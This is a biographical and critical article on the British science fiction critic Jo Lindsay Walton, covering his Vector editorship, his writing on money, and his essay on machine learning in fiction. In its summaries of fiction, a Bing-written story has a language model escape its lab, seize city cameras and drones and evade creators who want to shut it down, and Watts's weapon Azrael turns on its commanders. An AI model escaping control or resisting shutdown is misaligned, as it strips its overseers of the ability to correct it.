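# Jo Lindsay Walton: career, fiction, criticism and work on artificial intelligence

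## University posts and the editing of Vector

Jo Lindsay Walton is a British science fiction writer and critic and a researcher at the University of Sussex, which sometimes lists him as Joseph Walton. For several years he and the environmental scientist Polina Levontin edited *Vector*, the critical journal of the British Science Fiction Association (BSFA). Much of his fiction and criticism is about money and what might replace it. More recently he has written about the effects of artificial intelligence on the climate and about how poorly, in his view, science fiction prepares readers for machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to data instead of writing the software's rules by hand.

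Walton, who is not a computer scientist, owes his standing on AI to an essay and a research project. The essay, "Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction", appeared in early 2024 in the *SFRA Review*, a journal of science fiction studies. Campbell (2024) called it "long and marvellous" in *From the SFRA Review*, the editor's introduction to that issue. The project, Sustainable AI Futures, which Walton co-leads, studies AI and the environment (Sussex Digital Humanities Lab, *Sustainable AI Futures*, 2026).

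Campbell's introduction calls him "Jo Walton", which invites a common confusion with the Welsh fantasy author of that name. She was born in 1964, moved to Canada in 2002 and has her own entry in the SF Encyclopedia, *Walton, Jo*. Both writers were on the non-fiction shortlist for the 2020 BSFA Awards, and the BSFA added a note to *The BSFA Awards 2020 shortlists* telling voters that they were different people.

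### University posts

The earliest criticism listed on Walton's CV is an essay on Brutalism and Marxism in two J.G. Ballard novels, published in winter 2009 in *Vector*, the journal he would later edit. A year later *Vector* published his essay on the science and science fiction of contemporary warfare. He took a master's degree in Social and Political Theory at Birkbeck, according to Vector's *New editors incoming* (2017), and then a PhD in Creative Writing at Northumbria University, where he also taught from 2013 to 2016. He worked on the subject of his doctorate, "Moneykins: Using Speculative Fiction to Re-Imagine Finance", for most of the next decade.

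In 2016–17 Walton was a teaching fellow in English literature and creative writing at Leicester and writer-in-residence at Surrey. He also became an associate lecturer at Bath Spa in 2016, a post he still lists. In 2017–18 he held a fellowship at Edinburgh's Institute for Advanced Studies in the Humanities with a project on "speculative finance". His talk there, advertised on the institute's *Marvellous Moneys* page, compared currencies invented by novelists with real experiments in local money. The page still gives his affiliation as Leicester, although, according to his CV, that post ended in 2017.

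He moved to Sussex in 2018, to what is now the Sussex Digital Humanities Lab. "Digital humanities" usually means using computers to study texts, archives and other cultural material. The lab's members do this, and they also use humanities methods to study computing. The lab opened in 2014/15 as the Sussex Humanities Lab, and in 2023 the university made it one of its Centres of Excellence. *Sussex Digital Humanities Lab Report 2025* (Dennison, Eldridge and colleagues, 2025) describes four research clusters: critical digital humanities and archives; creative computing and play; AI, computational society and culture; and "experimental ecologies", which covers relations between people, technology and the environment. The projects range from an oral history of the BBC to new musical instruments. Over ten years the lab's members submitted 168 bids for outside funding, worth £49.8 million, and won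 £11.0 million.

Walton's CV lists him at Sussex as Research Fellow in Critical and Cultural Theory from 2018 to 2022, Research Fellow in Arts, Climate and Technology until 2024, and Senior Research Fellow since then. It omits his latest promotion; by March 2026 the lab was calling him Principal Research Fellow in Arts, Climate and Technology. Other pages give different titles, probably because they are out of date or use a generic label. An undated University of Sussex staff list still has "Critical & Cultural Theory", and the lab's 2025 report has "Research Fellow in Digital Humanities". A 2024 profile, Future Observatory's *Joseph Walton*, matches the CV and adds that he mostly teaches game studies and sustainability.

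The new title came after a similar change in the lab. Its members set up a working group on carbon use and environmental impact in 2019 and published an environmental strategy in 2020, according to the lab's own *Digital Humanities and the Climate Crisis*. By November 2023 Walton had a grant from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, for a six-month project with the company Greenpixie on data about emissions from cloud computing. Dennison (2023) announced the project in *Designing the Future of Cloud Emissions Data*.

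Much of Walton's work is collaborative. He and Liz Stainforth wrote "Computing Utopia" (2019), about computer-planned economies in history and fiction, and he edited a book on poetry and work with Ed Luker. He also worked with the legal scholar Bonnie Holligan and the artist Elias Youssef on the Wildlaw Judgment Generator, a small artwork that grew out of a real dispute over fishing rights. Walton, Levontin, the Ugandan writer Dilman Dila, Maurice Ssebisubi and Jana Kleineberg made *Kampala Yénkya*, a storytelling game about climate futures. Kleineberg had already worked with Walton and Levontin on a short guide to visualising uncertainty (2020).

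Levontin is Walton's most frequent collaborator. She has a doctorate in fisheries science from Imperial College London and master's degrees in environmental science, in algebra and number theory, and in comparative literature. Her scientific work is on modelling risk and presenting evidence to decision-makers. When she joined *Vector*, she had recently written criticism about how Nigerian speculative fiction portrays scientists.

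### The BSFA and *Vector*

The BSFA and *Vector* both date from 1958. The association has no paid staff, and *Vector*'s editors are also volunteers. Anyone can join the BSFA, and members receive *Vector*, the writers' magazine *Focus* and a review magazine. *Vector*'s readers include fans, novelists and academics, so it may publish a refereed article alongside a convention report or an interview.

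*Vector* announced Walton and Levontin as its new editors in August 2017, but Anna McFarlane stayed on for issue 285, and the pair took over with issue 286 in early 2018. Sources therefore differ on when Walton's editorship began. His CV dates it from the appointment, while sources that give 2018 date it from his first issue. The CV also calls him "chief editor", but the autumn 2018 masthead lists him and Levontin as "Editors" (Vector, 2018).

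They moved the journal towards themed issues, often with a specialist guest editor. Themes included speculative economics, African and Afrodiasporic science fiction, contemporary art (issue 292, 2020), and Chinese and Sinodiasporic work (issue 293, guest-edited by Yen Ooi and Regina Kanyu Wang). The journal also published criticism that was sceptical of the genre's hopes. In issue 288, Kiely and O'Brien (2018) argued in *Science Friction* that the near-future stories they had read gave little support to the idea that capitalist technology would lead out of capitalism, and that more of it was likely to bring a worse version of the same system. In 2020, the BSFA also put sixty years of back issues online with the fan-history archive Fanac.

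Levontin made the cover of *Vector* 296, *SFF & Justice* (2022), with an image generator. In the issue's editorial, Walton used the cover to complain that science fiction had shed little light on AI as it actually exists. That complaint grew into the 2024 essay.

### Applied science fiction

The next issue, 297, was the biggest the journal had produced. The novelist Stephen Oram guest-edited it on the theme of "Futures", and the BSFA made it with the Institute of Development Studies, a think tank affiliated with Sussex. Its subject was applied science fiction, the use of science fiction for practical ends such as policy, planning or research. Armies, companies, charities and UN agencies have commissioned such work. Vector's *Applied Science Fiction* lists an interview with the art director of a project at the UN refugee agency, another with two leaders of Radical Ocean Futures, and articles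 on military intelligence and statistics.

Walton and Levontin's (2023) editorial in *Vector 'Futures'* starts from climate change. Ordinary risk management involves listing risks, quantifying them and deciding how to treat each one. Nobody can reliably quantify a cascade of collapsing ecosystems and shifting ocean currents, so organisations have begun to look to stories instead. The editors examine four accounts of how a story might be useful and find fault with all of them.

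Walton and Levontin doubt that novelists can model possible futures, which is the most familiar account of what science fiction does. On that account, a writer extrapolates from a plausible premise, and a policymaker learns about an unintended side effect. But a conditional forecast is still a prediction, and the writer must also know which premises allow one. In practice, they say, writers more often illustrate a forecast that experts have already made, and the vividness of the story strengthens any bias in the forecast. Some military clients have hired writers specifically to illustrate forecasts.

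A second account, traditional in science fiction studies, is that fiction changes what people can imagine. The critic Darko Suvin calls this "cognitive estrangement", seeing one's own world as strange and therefore open to change. On this account the premise need not be plausible, since a story about a fairy queen can make property law look strange as effectively as a forecast can. The editors question the size of the effect. Falling in love, emigrating, losing one's faith or becoming disabled also changes how a person sees the world, and no one has shown convincingly that a novel does so more reliably or more deeply.

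The third account is that science fiction supplies words for new things, and the standard example is "cyberspace". Walton and Levontin accept that this happens and that it affects how people develop and regulate technology. But "applied" implies some control, and writers have very little. Few coined words spread beyond the genre, and those that do change their meaning. Influence can also go wrong. Elon Musk has named the socialist novelist Iain M. Banks as a source for his idea of a good future, and the editors suspect that Banks would not have endorsed the result.

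The last account ties science fiction to activism. Walton and Levontin's example is adrienne maree brown's *Emergent Strategy* (2017), which draws lessons for organisers from Octavia Butler's novels. They like this approach better because it attaches the fiction to something that could plausibly cause change anyway, such as training in nonviolent direct action. But they worry that reducing a novel to a maxim removes the particular circumstances in which Butler's characters act, which readers could compare with their own. A rule such as "Never a failure, always a lesson" leaves out those circumstances, and some campaigns get only one narrow chance to succeed.

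The editors then make a harsher case against the whole field, arguing that writers and artists gain from the belief that their work transforms the world, while hardly anyone gains from checking whether it does. They also question whether clients come back, comparing applied science fiction to a street snack that nearly everyone tries once and nobody buys again. They conclude that this argument goes "a little too far", and that science fiction probably makes a difference that no existing theory explains.

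Unusually for a special issue, the editors supply the best argument against its theme, but their answer to the sceptic is weaker than the sceptic's case. They cite the contents of the issue as evidence, though much of it was written by people who make or promote applied science fiction, whose interest in the matter the editors had just called a problem. They also don't answer the question about returning clients, which is the one that somebody could settle by counting.

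### The handover to Phoenix Alexander

The BSFA had been looking for a larger editorial team, and it found a new editor-in-chief in Phoenix Alexander, one of the journal's guest editors. Alexander, a librarian who curates the large science fiction collection at the University of California, Riverside, had edited an issue on Greek science fiction in spring 2022 and was working with Stewart C. Baker on another about libraries. In September 2023, Alexander greeted readers as editor-in-chief in *Introductions and dream audits* (Alexander, 2023) and thanked "the Vector gods (aka. Jo and Polina)" for the choice.

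Walton's CV gives 2024 as the end of his chief editorship, but the October 2022 masthead already lists him as "editor at large", with Levontin as managing editor. He had probably stepped back by then, and his successor was certainly in post a year later. The date in the CV may be that of the first issues published after the change. In the journal's own list, Vector's *Magazine*, Alexander first appears as editor, alongside Levontin, with issue 300 in winter 2024. Walton still writes for *Vector*, and issue 301 carried his article on energy economies in science fiction.

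### Gender and voting in the BSFA Awards

Walton and Levontin's best-known subject at *Vector* was imagined societies. In 2024 they studied the voting habits of members of the British Science Fiction Association (BSFA), which has given awards every year since 1970. BSFA members choose the winners together with the members of Eastercon, the national science fiction convention. SF Encyclopedia's *British Science Fiction Association Award* describes the voting base as relatively narrow, so the habits of a modest number of people can affect the results.

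In *Gender, Democracy, and SF/F Literary Awards* (2024), Walton and Levontin studied the BSFA Awards alongside the Hugo Awards, the best-known prizes in the genre, and the Sputnik Awards, a voting experiment that Walton ran in 2015–16 and lists among his artworks. They compared the ballots of men and women and found that men were more likely than women to vote for books by men and tended to rank more of the shortlist.

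The second difference matters because of how the votes are counted. Under the Alternative Vote, each voter ranks the nominees. If no nominee has a majority of first preferences, the one with the fewest is eliminated and each of those ballots moves to the voter's next choice. This repeats until a nominee has a majority. A ballot stops counting once every nominee it ranks has been eliminated, so a ballot that ranks eight nominees will usually count in more rounds than one that ranks two. If men rank more nominees, their votes will on average count in more rounds.

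In the 2020 awards, men were 80% more likely than women to rank more than six nominees, according to *Gender, democracy, and SFF literary awards*, a blog post with an extract from the article (Walton, 2024). That year was a good test because a tie for fifth place had left ten novels on the shortlist, and voters had just over six weeks, from 18 February to 3 April 2021, to read any they had not already read. Walton and Levontin see this as weak evidence that men are more willing to vote for books they have not read. They also offer a more innocent explanation, that the men in this group read more science fiction, and more kinds of it, during the year. Both explanations could be true, and the ballots alone are not enough to tell them apart.

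The 80% figure is a ratio between two rates, so it would be the same whether many voters or only a few filled in long ballots. It also covers only seventh place and below, and the paper says preferences that low are unlikely to affect who wins. The figure is therefore good evidence that voting habits differ, but poor evidence that this affects results. A recount with every ballot cut to the same length would show whether any of the winners change. The paper adds that BSFA voters may not resemble the British public, in which more women than men read every day.

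Walton had non-fiction shortlisted in these awards for both 2019 and 2020, though his CV records the second only as a longlisting. He and Levontin put more weight on asking voters and organisers to reflect on their own habits than on a new way of counting votes. They also suggest that fan awards would be a good place to try out new forms of democracy, because little is at stake compared with a public election.

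## Fiction, games and criticism about money

Walton's doctorate and his later stories and criticism all treat money as a system people have designed. It records what they owe and influences what they do next, and its rules could be different. A writer can therefore change the rules and imagine how people would live under them. Some of the results are postcapitalist, meaning they imagine an economic order after capitalism, with or without money.

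After the 2008 financial crisis, others made larger claims for such fiction. In his foreword to Davies's collection *Economic Science Fictions* (2018), to which Walton contributed, the critic Mark Fisher argued that "the economy" already consists of fictions, meaning shared ideas that organise people's experience. He also argued that opponents of capitalism need fictions of their own. Walton and Levontin were less sure, and wondered in their editorial for Vector's *Future Economics* (2018) whether theorists from other fields were romanticising science fiction because their own fields had run out of answers.

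### A currency made of feelings

Walton's most detailed example is Whuffie, the reputation currency in Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003). He wrote about it in the Science Fiction Foundation's *Foundation 137* (2020). Doctorow's characters live in the "Bitchun Society", which has no government, companies or ordinary money. Machines supply nearly everything, and the dead can return from a backup in a new body. But people with more Whuffie are first to get the few things that are still scarce, such as the best seats, the front of a queue and the most popular volunteer jobs.

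In the novel, a network reads people's minds, detects how they feel about one another and adjusts their Whuffie without anyone deciding to award it. Julius, the narrator, gains Whuffie when a character called Lil thinks well of him and loses some when she disapproves. A guest who enjoys a party raises the organiser's score even without knowing who the organiser is. A person's score also varies with the viewer, because it reflects the opinions of people the viewer respects. Doctorow is vague about how Whuffie is spent. A high score brings priority, but people don't normally hand Whuffie over as they would cash.

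Walton thinks Whuffie is strange because nobody chooses to give it, whereas an Uber passenger chooses to rate a driver. He thinks readers miss this if they see Whuffie as a forecast of Uber ratings and Instagram likes. He prefers to believe Julius, who says that Whuffie captured "the true essence of money", and he explains the remark with the credit theory, which says money is a promise to pay that people can pass on. Its main rivals are the commodity theory, which says money starts as something everyone wants, such as gold or cigarettes, and chartalism, which says a state creates demand for its money by requiring people to pay taxes in it.

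Walton illustrates the credit theory with Terry Pratchett's *Making Money* (2007), in which the wealthy Cosmo Lavish offers a bribe in the form of a signed note for $10,000. The recipient could sign the note over to someone else, who could use it to pay a third person. Until someone asked Cosmo to honour it, the city would have $10,000 more in circulation. Banks do much the same when they lend, creating a deposit in the borrower's account in return for a promise to repay slightly more later. The deposit is new money, so the amount of money in an economy depends heavily on who can persuade a bank to lend. Walton suggests that this is why people imagine entrepreneurs as almost magical figures whose promises bring wealth into existence.

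Everyone in the Bitchun Society has to be an entrepreneur, because approval creates credit and every social act is also a pitch to a possible investor. Debra, who leads an aggressive volunteer group, is the best at this. She hires an assassin, promising Whuffie from herself and more from her team. But the team knows nothing about the deal, and Debra has her own memory of it wiped. Gratitude therefore cannot explain the assassin's new score, and Walton asks whether Whuffie has, for once, changed hands like cash. He concludes that wealth that seems to come from nowhere may come from violence that everyone has forgotten.

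One episode is weak evidence for this argument, and it might just be a gap in Doctorow's plotting. The comparison with credit is also weak in one respect. Walton says that every Whuffie asset has a matching liability somewhere in the system, but with a bank loan it is clear who has to pay, and it is hard to see what Lil owes anyone because she likes Julius.

Doctorow later called the Bitchun Society a dystopia, and in *Walkaway* (2017), an informal prequel, his characters attack reputation economies. Kirsten Bussière argued in Vector's economics issue that people with good reputations get more chances to improve them, much as money goes to the rich, and that ranking encourages people to cheat. Walton accepts that the Bitchun Society has deep faults but disagrees that it is a dystopia. He places *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* among the "ambiguous utopias", novels that show serious problems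 in a society their writers still partly want.

### Who decides where new money goes

"Public Money and Democracy", Walton's chapter in Davies's collection, is half story and half essay. In the story, a near-future British government plans to decide where new money first appears, instead of leaving that to commercial banks. Under the "QED Option", a national investment bank, charities and new funding bodies would spend the money on social housing, transport and green industry. Under the "Apache Option", it would go to the armed forces, police, courts, prisons, the royal family and Battersea Dogs and Cats Home.

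Laing is a freelance journalist whose job is to make QED look foolish, and software writes most of her copy. Then an automated process drops her from her agency and cuts off the software, so she has to finish the article herself. The same evening, because of a false alarm from a threat-detection system, a police marksman shoots her boyfriend, Abiodun, who has been an intern at the Department of Health for six years. He never recovers the movement in his shoulders. The Apache Option becomes law. Years later, after a series of unforeseen changes, Britain leads the world in the democratic management of shared resources.

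Walton's main claim in the essay is that a society chooses how to create money. In theory, Walton writes, the Bank of England could put all the new money in one person's account, on condition that they spent it or gave it away within a time limit, and they could "blow it all on chutney". The silly example illustrates that leaving the choice to banks and their borrowers is also a policy and needs defending.

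Walton then compares two ways of making such choices, a commons, in which a group manages a limited resource together, and "algocracy", or government by algorithm. Both are alternatives to markets and bureaucracies, and both can change their rules in response to feedback. A commons requires more participation, because its members have to explain to one another what they want, while an algorithm needs only people's data. Walton asks whether democratic institutions could use the same data-gathering methods to involve more people. He suggests spending new money directly on public purposes, borrowing the methods companies use to find out whom their decisions affect, and studying the informal rules that co-operatives already follow.

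Abiodun has a more inventive proposal. As a hobby, he designs markets and puts them on a crowdfunding site, where strangers can back them. He might design one to create a hundred new steel jobs in Redcar over five years. Backers receive credits equal to their pledge, which lose some of their value unless they are spent as he intended.

Walton himself raises the main objection to QED, that it is too centralised and technocratic, with a hint of totalitarianism. Its defenders could answer that the Bank of England already manages the growth of the money supply and the Treasury already allocates public funds. He finds this insufficient, because institutions may do their present work well without being ready to make money democratic. He is better at finding the problem than at solving it, and he calls his own suggestions "almost" as speculative as the story and concedes that its happy ending may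 look "a little convenient". A review for LSE complained that the book's contributors did not always settle on a conclusion. This chapter does not settle on one either, though Walton says he wanted the story to be "noisy" because any real reform would have to compete with other people's reforms.

### Economies planned by computer

Some postcapitalist writers want to do without money. The standard argument against them dates from 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises replied to socialists who wanted the state to plan production. As Davies explains in his introduction, Mises held that people value different things and that no expert can say who is right. Prices turn these preferences into numbers, so producers can see what people want, and without prices planners would have to guess.

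In *Computing Utopia* (2019), Stainforth and Walton examine economies, some real projects and others fictional, in which computers largely determine who gets what. They argue that such planning need not lead to either dictatorship or a more efficient capitalism. They draw partly on the history of the Soviet Union, where Viktor Glushkov proposed a national network of computing centres (OGAS) to manage the economy. Planners soon realised that they could not centralise every decision, because the computers were too weak and the system was too hard to formalise. They considered letting parts of the economy regulate themselves within a national plan, but the government never carried out the more radical proposals.

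Chile's Project Cybersyn, which ran from 1971 to 1973 under the socialist president Salvador Allende, had one central computer and a network of telex machines. Factories would send in data, and officials and workers would meet in a futuristic operations room to deal with problems. Stafford Beer, the British management scientist who helped design it, wanted factories to keep their autonomy and called the design a weapon against bureaucracy. The historian Eden Medina points out that the state appointed the factories' top managers, so giving those managers better tools might also have increased the state's control. The military coup of 1973 ended the project. In Jorge Baradit's novel *Synco* (2008), the coup fails, and the completed system turns Chile into a surveillance state.

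Stainforth and Walton find a more hopeful example in Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974). The people of Anarres have no money or government, and computers match workers with jobs. Nobody has to accept a posting, and those who do nothing still eat, but the neighbours' disapproval is powerful. When the computers assign Tirin, a playwright, to repair roads, he protests that there must be a mistake, but he goes after they repeat the posting.

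Matthew De Abaitua's *If Then* (2015) is much darker. After an economic collapse, a system called the Process runs the English town of Lewes. It monitors people's bodies and lives, then makes and distributes what it calculates they need. Its stated goal is fairness, which it measures in more than 120 ways. Later it recreates the fighting at Suvla Bay in 1915, including the suffering. One of its defenders says this will prevent a greater disaster, but nobody can check. Stainforth and Walton connect this uncertainty with machine learning, whose calculations can involve too many variables for a person to follow. They also compare the Process with companies like Uber and Airbnb, which seldom issue a plan but design the rules under which everyone else trades.

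Serious people tried to combine computer planning with local control, but neither OGAS nor Cybersyn was ever completed, so the history can't show that the combination works. A novel can't show it either. Stainforth and Walton mention the debate that Mises began but don't try to settle it. They also warn that replacing wages and rents with data would not guarantee freedom from domination.

### *Star Trek* and merit

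In 2019 Walton also published "Away Day", an essay on *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and what its subtitle calls "the Utopia of Merit". It made the BSFA shortlist. He returned to the series briefly in his *Foundation* article, where he reads the *Star Trek* of the 1980s and 1990s as a reply to critics of earlier utopias, who feared that people would stop striving if they no longer competed for money. In his reading, the programme's answer is that people would still have a vocation and care about excellence and honour.

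*Star Trek*, however, easily avoids the economic problem. Its people gave up money after inventing the replicator, a machine that makes goods on demand. The 2025 survey *Touring Post-Capitalist Imaginaries after 2008* mostly leaves such stories aside because they depend on a "convenient" fantasy device. That is a good reason not to treat *Star Trek* as an economic model, but it matters less for the question of merit, because even unlimited goods would not let everyone be captain of the *Enterprise*. The Bitchun Society likewise cannot give everyone the best seats and jobs.

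### Stories and games

Walton's fiction is mostly short and published in magazines, in anthologies and by small presses. He lists his one novel, *Invocation* (2013), as a "novel / digital artwork", and Fireside's *Contributor profile* calls it a fantasy. As Francis Crot he published *Hax* (2011), a mixed-media novella, and he co-wrote a story under the name Lorqi Blinks. He has also published poetry under various names.

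"The Internet of Things Your Mother Never Told You" appeared in *Twelve Tomorrows*, an anthology from *MIT Technology Review*, which Walton dates to 2016. Its narrator, Eledy, is about four but exaggerates her age to sound more plausible. In *The Internet of Oh and One More Things*, Walton (2015) listed the reading behind the story, including a paper on software that writes captions for pictures, another on how easily people can fool neural networks, and books and articles on finance, reparations and the history of women and psychiatry. One of the story's inventions, NeurodiversiME, works partly by scraping existing text and reshaping it. To mirror this method, Walton copied 22 words from William Gibson and 49 from the philosopher Max Black.

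In a review of the anthology for Strange Horizons, Z. Irene Ying read the story as a homage to Gibson in its attention to how people on the margins repurpose technology, but found it bloodier than Gibson's cool prose.

"Froggy Goes Piggy" (2017) deals more directly with work and automation. Personal Anthology's *‘Froggy Goes Piggy’ by Jo L. Walton* summarises the plot. Narnia, a freelancer, sells recordings of her own movements for use in animation. When she develops cancer, an animated figure whose movements she recognises as her own tells her that she will not receive treatment. Her cryptocurrencies take the form of a frog and then a pig. The story gives bodies to both her balance and the automated refusal, and Narnia has to face them.

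Walton also makes games, including the climate game *Kampala Yénkya*. He describes *Connections* (2018) as both a storytelling game and a tool for exploring scenarios, and *Heterotopia Hooks* (2020) is a sourcebook for tabletop role-playing. In 2024 he edited the book *Utopia on the Tabletop*. Not all the games are about money, but they are probably connected to his criticism, because a game designer writes rules that other people then work out how to live with.

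### *After Capitalism* and "Money as AI"

Lever Press lists Walton's *After Capitalism* for June 2027, after an earlier date of 2026. So far it is known only from the publisher's description of a 515-page book, free to read online, about money, work, food, energy and climate science in science fiction. The writers discussed range from Edward Bellamy to Octavia Butler and Wole Talabi. One question in the description is whether science fiction makes room for real alternatives or merely helps capitalism to reinvent itself. Chapter 8, "Money as AI", is about whether money is a kind of AI and whether people could reprogram it. The next chapter is about abolishing money.

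Walton may have reached this question through his earlier work, though this is an inference. By 2015 he was reading about neural networks and finance for the same story. In 2018 he included government by algorithm in an essay on creating money, and a year later he and Stainforth wrote about the Process, which does much of what money used to do. In the *Foundation* article he contrasted Whuffie, which always matches what people feel, with the Process, whose reasoning people cannot follow. Near the end of the article he included "Is money Artificial Intelligence?" in a long list of questions about what money might be, but did not answer it.

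The comparison also appears in older science fiction. Gerry Canavan has studied how the genre, especially American work from the Cold War, portrays planned economies, financial markets and capitalism itself as artificial intelligences. Walton's idea of reprogramming may be more distinctive, since he had already imagined markets whose rules anyone could write.

Walton had already supplied an objection to this comparison in "Public Money and Democracy", where he remarked that "everything turns into an algorithm if you squint at it hard enough". If money is an AI because it follows rules and responds to information, then so is a tax office, and the comparison explains little. Reprogramming money would also be difficult in practice. On the credit theory, most new money comes from many separate loans, so there is no single program to rewrite. A government could bring lending decisions under public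 control, as in the QED Option, but it would then face the objections to central control that Walton raised in 2018.

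## The argument that science fiction misinforms readers about machine learning

In *Torque Control*, the "Writing Futures" editorial about Levontin's AI-generated *Vector* cover, Walton (2022) pointed out that nobody knows how to write a program that will paint whatever a person asks for, so programmers get the computer to work it out from millions of pictures by human artists. Pundits mostly forgot those artists when they argued over whether the software was a tool or a person, and whether the software, its owner or its user should own the results. Walton thought that science fiction fans should have been well prepared for this debate, but that they were used to asking whether a machine could think, feel, love or dream.

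In a footnote, Walton admitted that his generalisations were "no doubt" unfair and asked readers for good stories about machine learning. Walton (2024) says in *Critical design fiction and the Torment Nexus* that the 2024 essay began as half of an overlong chapter on *AI 2041*, a book of stories by Chen Qiufan with commentaries by the technologist Kai-Fu Lee.

### How machine learning works

In machine learning, people choose a statistical model, data and a measure of success, and a training program adjusts the model until it scores well. In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, Walton calls this applied statistics.

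Chatbots and image generators use a form of machine learning called deep learning. The software turns words or pictures into numbers and passes them through layers of small calculations, known as neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by its own weight and adds up the results. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.1, the sum is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. The neuron then adds a constant and applies an "activation function" to the total, which lets the network represent curves and more complicated patterns as well as straight lines. The result goes to the next layer.

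The weights usually start as random numbers, so the first answers are useless. If the task is to name fruit, the training data might be photographs that people have labelled "apple" or "orange". A formula called the loss function measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and the training program repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the error. Other methods need no labels. To train an image generator, for example, developers add random noise to pictures and have the model learn to remove it.

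Walton stresses how much machine learning depends on people, who choose the data and the loss function and decide how to sell and regulate the product. The vocabulary hides their part. "Unsupervised learning" means only that nobody labelled the data, though it sounds like a machine exploring the world by itself.

### The parable and the argument

Walton opens the essay with a parable. Massacres happen every day near your home, and you discover a popular kind of story that asks you to sympathise with the murderers' weapons. The storytellers say that the stories are mostly for fun, but also teach that people might one day lose control of the weapons, and that the weapons' struggle for recognition is like that of the people they kill. Some scholars at a nearby university are preoccupied with whether the stories will influence the design of real weapons. Others complain that the stories neglect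 peaceful uses, such as setting off a controlled avalanche with a bomb. You find some critics of the whole genre, but only after a long search.

The weapons stand for AI. AI has military uses, but Walton is mainly thinking of "slow violence", such as worsening inequality and damage to the environment. The parable is good satire, but it assumes much of what Walton needs to show. Anyone who thinks AI does more good than harm will reject the comparison with a massacre. The parable also makes the fear of losing control look silly by applying it to knives and bombs, which do nothing on their own, whereas some software can act without a person directing each step.

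The argument is that most science fiction about AI is about whether machines can feel or will revolt. Such stories are badly suited to showing the harm that real systems do, because most of it is unlike anything a person would do. Writers who do take up machine learning often muddle it. The conclusion is that recent science fiction is "a generally poor space" for thinking about the politics and ethics of AI.

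There is reasonable evidence for the claim about subject matter. In a post of May 2023, "Why isn't science fiction interested in AI?", Walton noted that the SF Encyclopedia still said most writers would expect an AI to be self-aware. Hugh Howey's "Machine Learning" (2018), despite its title, is about robots who build a space elevator and rebel. In 2023 *Vector* asked a version of Microsoft's Bing that ran on GPT-4 for a story about a language model in Kampala. In the resulting story, *I am a large language model…*, the model escapes from its lab, takes over the city's cameras and drones, and evades creators who want to kill it. One prompt is weak evidence, but the plot presumably came from the human writing in the training data.

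Walton's list of real harms includes biased decisions, surveillance, lost skills and disinformation. Mackenzie Jorgensen, a computer scientist, gave a good example in an interview with Vector. A bank's model predicts that an applicant will repay a loan, the bank lends the money, and the applicant defaults and ends up with a worse credit score. The prediction has harmed the applicant even though it led the bank to approve the loan. No one in this example is hostile, and a robot uprising would be a poor metaphor for it. Walton adds that stories of revolt make it hard to show that such harms fall mostly on people who are already marginalised.

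### Klara and Azrael

The narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is an artificial companion. Towards the end, a scientist called Capaldi wants to open the "black box" of her brain. Walton thinks Ishiguro has taken a real problem with machine learning and applied it to a character who doesn't have it. A machine-learning model is opaque because its results depend on patterns among a great many numbers, which nobody can easily turn into reasons. A system may also be opaque because a company keeps it secret, or because the public lacks the training to understand it. None of this applies to Klara, who reflects on what she does, often explains it, and is opaque only in the way that people are.

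This fairly describes what readers get, since they can read Klara's thoughts, but it is less fair to Capaldi, who can't. A modern chatbot can also explain its answers fluently, but its developers cannot assume that the explanation matches the calculation. Someone in Capaldi's position could likewise have a reason to look inside Klara even after listening to her at length.

Peter Watts tried much harder to keep human feeling out of "Malak" (2010), a story about an autonomous weapon called Azrael. The weapon marks friends green, neutrals blue and enemies red, but has no experience of colour. When it reinterprets its mission and attacks its own commanders, Watts insists that it feels no thrill or relief. Walton finds that Watts's wording still suggests feeling. Azrael "hesitated" and is "uncertain", and even "remorseless" suggests something that might have felt remorse.

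Walton's reading is convincing, but the difficulty seems to come more from English than from science fiction. A journalist describing the same weapon would face the same difficulty, because most verbs for seeing and choosing come from human life. Walton accepts that some of this language is unavoidable. If so, "Malak" is weak evidence against the genre, and Watts may deserve credit for imagining a machine that turns on its makers without hating them.

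Holli Mintzer's "Tomorrow Is Waiting" (2011) is a clearer case of confusion, because it uses "sentient" to mean both conversational skill and the capacity to feel. A student accidentally creates a sentient Kermit the Frog for a class assignment. Her teacher calls him close to sentient because he can answer questions that nobody scripted, which ChatGPT can do too. The student, however, feels guilty about putting him on show, as though he could suffer.

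### What a language model stores

In Jeff Hewitt's satire "The Big Four v. ORWELL" (2023), a language model called ORWELL has a "lossless lexicon" containing every written work made available to it. Walton objects that real models generally do not hold exact copies of their training texts. When a model can recite a text word for word, its developers usually treat this as a fault or security risk. Science fiction is supposed to make the familiar world look strange, but many readers already believe that real models store texts as ORWELL does, so the story confirms their mistake.

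Later research has made Hewitt look less wrong, because it shows that the numbers in a model's weights can contain enough information to rebuild a book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reported that Llama 3 models, which anyone can download, had memorised some books about ten times as thoroughly as the researchers' worst-case estimates. It also showed that a model could reconstruct a highly memorised book from a single opening passage. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) described how researchers recovered four whole books, including Orwell's *1984*, almost word for word from a commercial model.

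Walton's claim is still accurate with the word "generally" in it, because models memorise only part of their training data and none is a complete, lossless library. He also wrote that it is hard to prove that a well-trained model was trained on a particular text without access to the original data. But if a model produces a near-perfect copy of a heavily memorised book, that is strong evidence that the book was in its training data.

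His other technical claim has held up better. He wrote that to be certain of removing one short paragraph from GPT-4, the developer would have to retrain the model from scratch, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. He gave no source for the figure, and he conceded in a note that other methods may exist and that he does not understand the subject very well. Two years later, *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) still described full retraining as the "gold standard", though too expensive for modern language models. Researchers had tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books without full retraining, but others later found traces of the books in it. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concluded that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness.

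In the same note Walton suggests checking a model's answers and blocking unwanted text before users see it. That would be much cheaper, but it hides the text without changing the model. *Position* (2026) centres on this distinction, arguing that researchers should not call a method "unlearning" if it only stops a model from revealing something.

### Stories that do better

Ken Liu's "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) is written as advice to machines. Liu covers undisclosed data sources, persistent bias and exaggerated claims about what a system understands, and asks whether some jobs should go to an AI at all. He also invents "seeds" that improve training data, although people can't make sense of them. Walton likes that Liu imagines a breakthrough largely without suggesting that the machine is sentient.

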